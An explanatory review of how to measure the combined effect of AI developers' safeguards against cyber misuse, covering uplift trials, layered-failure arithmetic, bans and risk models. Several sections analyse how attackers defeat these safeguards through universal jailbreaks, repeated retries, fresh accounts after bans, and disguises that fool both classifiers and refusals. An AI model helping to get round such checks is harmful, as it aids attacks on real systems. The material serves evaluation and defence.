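Nobody has measured how much a developer's mitigations together reduce the help attackers get from a model. Several studies have compared people who use a model with people who don't, but no published cyber study seems to compare a guarded model with an unguarded one. Researchers have to calculate the combined effect from tests of separate layers, and the result can differ more than a hundredfold depending on whether the layers fail independently or together.

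### Block rates and successful attacks

Developers mostly publish benchmark scores, which show what a model can do, and block rates, the share of harmful requests that the mitigations stop. Neither measures how many attacks succeed because of the model. Mitigations that block 99% of harmful requests might prevent nearly every attack that needs many requests, or hardly any if attackers can keep trying. Some of the people they stop would have failed anyway, and others will succeed with different tools.

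*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of developers' safety frameworks. In most of these, a high capability score triggers a set of mitigations, but the risk itself is never estimated. As a result, nobody can tell how much the mitigations reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to showing the combined effect of all the layers. In the exploit-writing test, the model succeeded about 97% less often under the ordinary limits than under the looser limits for vetted defenders. But this figure applies to a user who gives up after a refusal, while an attacker would look for a way around it.

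### The ideal trial

To measure the combined effect directly, researchers would recruit several hundred people and randomly divide those at each skill level into three groups. Everyone would attempt the same attacks in an isolated test network, with the same time, internet access and ordinary hacking tools. One group would have no model, one would have the public version with all its mitigations, and one would have the same model with the mitigations switched off. If N, G and U are the success rates of these three groups, then

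share of uplift removed = (U − G) / (U − N)

If these rates were 10%, 20% and 40%, the trial would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the guarded and unguarded models. Detecting the smaller difference between the guarded model and no model would take about 200 people in each group, or 600 in total.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, is a good example of how to run such a trial. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards, and the investigators were blinded. The control group could use the internet, so the trial compared a model with the tools people already have. Only 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the control group completed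 the whole workflow. The trial did not test hacking, but it shows that a trial can reveal little when almost everyone fails.

An earlier uplift trial included both versions of a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-group trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts. It used the ordinary version of Claude 3 and a helpful-only version without refusals. The trial found no significant uplift, but with about ten people in each group, it could have detected only a very large difference.

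A cyber version would also need to give the group with the guarded model enough time and a large enough reward to look for ways past its defences, and participants should lose accounts as real attackers do. Otherwise the trial would measure only how the mitigations affect people who don't resist them. Letting the control group use open-weight models would lower the measured uplift.

Suitable test networks already exist. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) had 19 or 20 skilled attackers per experiment work in a simulated company network for two eight-hour days. They were studying attackers' cognitive biases, but the same setup would work for testing mitigations.

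### What studies with people have found

There are three controlled studies of how much models help people attack computer systems. The earliest is part of Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). The largest is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the research institute RAND carried out for AISI. The most recent, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers penetration testing.

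| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security | One hour with Llama 3 405B and one hour without | No significant difference for experts or novices |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | Half with leading 2025 models, half without | Mostly insignificant; on the easiest attack, completion rose by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants |
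| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in 20 pairs, matched on testing experience | Eight hours with or without an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65% got into the internal network with the model, 15% without |

In Meta's study, no novice finished all the phases of either challenge, even with the model's help. The study may understate what the model could do, because some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers in front of observers.

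RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the uplift for novices came in the first questions of each attack, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with the later work. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with a model, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without help.

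This trial also provides the only direct evidence of mitigations slowing people down. Half of the participants with a model encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, so about a fifth of the model group lost noticeable time to refusals. The trial had no group using unguarded models, so it can't show whether any of these participants would have succeeded without the refusals.

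RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Both models were publicly available, so their mitigations evidently did not prevent this. Such challenges are a normal way to learn security and a developer may want to allow them, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But it suggests that the small uplift in the 2025 trial was due more to the limits of chatbots than to the strength of their defences.

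The newer trial by Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect. All 40 testers got into the internet-facing part of the network, but 13 of the 20 with the model reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The difference is 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 24 to 76). Testers with the model also found an average of 15.3 security problems, compared with 5.6 for those without it, although a tester without the model had the best individual score.

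The same agent working alone found 22 problems but never reached the internal network, so an automated test would have missed the uplift from combining the model with a person. Such experiments also need well-isolated networks, because 15 of the 20 testers with the model in this trial attacked or scanned systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without it.

Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely interrupts authorised testing for safety reasons, so their result is closer to the uplift from an unguarded model (U − N). RAND's models had at least some active mitigations, so its result is closer to the uplift from a guarded model (G − N). Subtracting one result from the other would not give the effect of the mitigations, because the two studies used different models, tasks and participants.

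Other studies of people hacking with AI don't estimate uplift reliably. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 competition teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages from a live contest, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how an agent helps novices learn. Both are mainly about how people work with a model.

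### Independent and shared failures

Without a trial, any estimate of the combined effect depends on how the failures are related. Suppose an attack needs the model's help at five steps, and the mitigations block each step 80% of the time, independently of the other steps. Then 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of attempts get through, about one in 3,100.

Now suppose that in 5% of attempts the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works on every step. The share that gets through becomes

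0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.03%

This is 157 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the jailbreak. Blocking ordinary attempts 99% of the time instead of 80% would lower the total only to 5.00%. Halving the share of attackers who have the jailbreak would almost halve the total.

Assuming independence can make a defence look far better than it is. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a simple model of a 50-step process in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help from the AI and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best red teamer's results, the model gives an attacker a 60% chance of full help at each step and a 40% chance of half the detail. This lowers the average success rate per step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 independent steps from about 7.7% to 0.0002%. The paper describes this as a reduction of five orders of magnitude, and stresses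 that it is only an illustration.

The result is very different if an attacker's technique works either at every step or at none. If 60% of attackers get full help at every step and the other 40% get half the detail at every step, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 7.7%, or about 4.6%. The same red-team figures then imply a reduction of only 40%. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, but full independence is a poor assumption because a technique that gets one request past a classifier often works on similar requests.

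Failures can also be shared between layers at a single step. If a second layer misses 20% of harmful requests overall, it is tempting to multiply this by the first layer's 20% and conclude that only 4% get past both. But the requests that the first layer missed may be unusually hard to recognise. If the second layer misses 60% of those, 12% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(passes all layers) = P(passes 1) × P(passes 2 | passed 1) × P(passes 3 | passed 1 and 2)

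and so on for further layers. Layers that use different kinds of evidence should do best. A classifier and the model's own refusals both judge the same text, so one clever disguise may fool both. Vetting and offline monitoring draw on other evidence, but even they can fail together when an attacker uses a stolen account.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, shows how easily one layer's effect can be mistaken for another's. Two systems with added controls seemed to distinguish harmful from harmless requests well. When the study separated the layers, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points of that ability, while the added controls contributed −4.3 and 0 points. The study concludes that evaluators should test the whole route by which a user reaches the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing layers separately to find weak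 parts and together to find failures that arise only in combination.

### Retries, bans and delay

The five-step example gave the attacker one try at each step. If the attacker gets *k* independent tries at each, the chance of completing all five is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)⁵:

| Tries allowed at each step | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 13.7% |
| 10 | 56.7% |

An 80% block rate therefore does little by itself against someone who can try ten times. Closing accounts limits the number of tries. Suppose that the attacker keeps trying, but each blocked request has a probability *b* of leading to a ban that ends the attack. The chance of completing all five steps is then

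(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*b*))⁵

The figure is 18.6% if one block in ten leads to a ban, and 0.4% if one in two does. But a developer can't simply ban people that often, because many blocked requests come from defenders.

If the attacker can open another account and continue, a ban only delays the attack. On average the attacker is blocked four times at each step, or 20 times in all, which leads to two bans at the lower ban rate and ten at the higher one. If each new account takes three days to obtain, the bans add 6 or 30 days. A month's delay may be enough for a defender to install a fix, and some attackers will give up. A well-funded group can prepare accounts in advance and avoid most of the wait.

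None of this helps against a universal jailbreak that never triggers a block, since there is nothing to ban the attacker for. Offline monitoring may still detect the activity, but perhaps not before a short attack is over.

### Estimating risk from time, money and damage

Researchers have tried three ways of turning test results into estimates of risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) treat mitigations as a way to make attackers spend more time. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example is about a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

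The developer first pays a red team to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and records how long this takes. To keep the results stable, it doesn't close the red team's accounts during this test. Instead, it tells the testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second red team measures separately. The expected damage per year is then

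R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the damage done by each success.
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds.

Mitigations shift *p*(*t*) to the right because the attacker needs more time to reach the same point. Uplift is the difference between R with the guarded model and R with no model.

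In an invented example, 100 attackers a year use an unguarded model. Each needs 60 days to reach a 50% chance of success, and 30% persist that long, so 15 succeed. If evading the mitigations takes another 60 days and only 10% persist for the full 120, 5 succeed. If 2 would have succeeded without any model, the mitigations cut the uplift from 13 successes a year to 3.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the mitigations useless. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that responds within one month keeps it acceptable. This works because the example counts only attempts lasting more than two weeks. In cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network within hours, so a one-month response would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem and acknowledge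 that the argument is also hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

Another difficulty is the assumption that attempts are independent, because one published jailbreak immediately reduces the time everyone else needs. In the example, testing sensibly continues after release and the red team can search for published jailbreaks, but the estimate still doesn't account for any published since the latest test.

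Google DeepMind measures the attacker's effort in money. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) compares its method to tracking inflation with a basket of goods. The basket contains common types of attack, which the researchers chose with the help of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI for cyberattacks. For each type, they used incident data and experts' estimates to find the stages that cost attackers most, then tested whether a model could carry out those stages.

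Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only 1 of the 12 hardest, which is very weak by 2026 standards. The framework's method is more useful than that result. It proposes comparing defences by the costs they impose on attackers, though it doesn't put a price on any particular model's mitigations. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack normally costs $60,000, an unguarded model lowers this to $15,000, and the guarded version lowers it only to $50,000. The mitigations have then removed $35,000 of the $45,000 that the unguarded model would save the attacker.

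Murray and colleagues, several of them at the non-profit SaferAI, go furthest and estimate damage in dollars. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Researchers calculate an attack's probability of success by multiplying the chances of completing each necessary step, given success at the previous step. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score.

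In the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The models multiply four uncertain factors, so if every estimate is 50% too high, the total is about five times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The models' most important limitation for judging mitigations is that they assume attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so they estimate uplift without mitigations. One could adjust for this by multiplying the uplift by the share of attackers who get past the defences, but nobody knows that share.

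All three methods combine measurements with a good deal of guesswork:

| Input | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the mitigations | Safety case | Measured by a red team |
| Time lost to each ban | Safety case | Measured by a second red team, with expert guesses about illegal methods |
| Number of attempts, attackers' patience, damage, and success without AI | Safety case | Expert guesses |
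| Success with the unguarded model | Safety case | Expert guesses informed by capability tests |
| Most expensive stages of an attack | Attackers' costs | Incident data and expert estimates |
| Ability to do the work at those stages | Attackers' costs | Measured on 50 challenges |
| Money saved by that ability | Attackers' costs | Largely judgement |
| Risk without AI | Damage models | Past incidents and case studies, reviewed by experts |
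| Effect of a benchmark score on each factor | Damage models | Guesses by nine experts for one scenario, and by a language model playing experts for the others |
| Attackers' access to the model | Damage models | Assumed to be complete |

The language model's guesses are a weak substitute for the experts'. In the one scenario that both estimated, they mostly agreed on probabilities, but the experts expected much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves about quantities such as the number of attackers.

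These methods are still useful because they show which guesses matter. If a developer publishes its safety case, critics can object to a particular number, such as the estimate of how long attackers will persist. The developer can best measure the safety case's inputs about its own mitigations and is least certain of those about attackers.

### What happens in the real world

Statistics on real attacks avoid most of this guesswork, but they don't show what caused a change. VulnCheck counted over 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 up to mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

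AI is revealing far more flaws, and the total has doubled, while the share that attackers exploit has held steady. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400. Neither the steady share nor the higher number can be attributed to the success or failure of mitigations.

VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in recorded flaws to AI, and much of the AI-assisted search for flaws is defensive. Each minor flaw that a defender reports lowers the share of recorded flaws that are exploited, without preventing any attacks. Attackers have always used only a small fraction of known flaws, because they need only a few that work on many targets. Flaws recorded in the autumn have also had little time to be exploited, and some exploitation goes unnoticed. The count of exploited flaws treats a flaw used against one company the same as a flaw used against thousands,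 and it leaves out attacks that rely on stolen passwords.

The 2026 totals do not show how much the mitigations reduced exploitation. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many flaws attackers would have exploited if developers had released the same models without the mitigations. They would also have to separate the effect of the mitigations from the effects of faster patching and of attackers switching to open-weight models.

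### The evidence for each mitigation

The table gives the most informative evidence for each layer. The effects are in different units and come from different models, so they can't be multiplied to give a combined figure.

| Mitigation | Best evidence | Size of the effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploit tasks solved fell from 90.5% to 81.0% | Small test; hacking skill seems to follow from coding skill |
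| Unlearning | Li and colleagues' exam on hacking knowledge | Removed about four fifths of the models' advantage over guessing | No test on real exploits; further training can restore the skill |
| Refusal training | OpenAI's jailbreak tests without classifiers | Failures fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra | Prompts written to defeat older models; agents seldom refuse harmful work split into stages |
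| Classifiers | Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5 on browser exploits | Flagged 407 of 410 attempts | Attempts were undisguised; also blocks defenders |
| Offline monitoring | Brown and colleagues' simulated campaigns | Linking accounts raised the share caught from 55% to 65.8% | Share missed on real services is unknown; alarms may come too late |
| Vetting and trusted access | Case reports only | Unknown | Stolen or shared accounts; no published count of attackers admitted |
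| All layers, against a user who doesn't try to evade them | OpenAI's exploit-writing test of GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% of tasks completed, against 92% with looser limits | Attackers do try to evade them |
| All layers, against skilled testers | Bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Hours of testing don't convert into attacks prevented |
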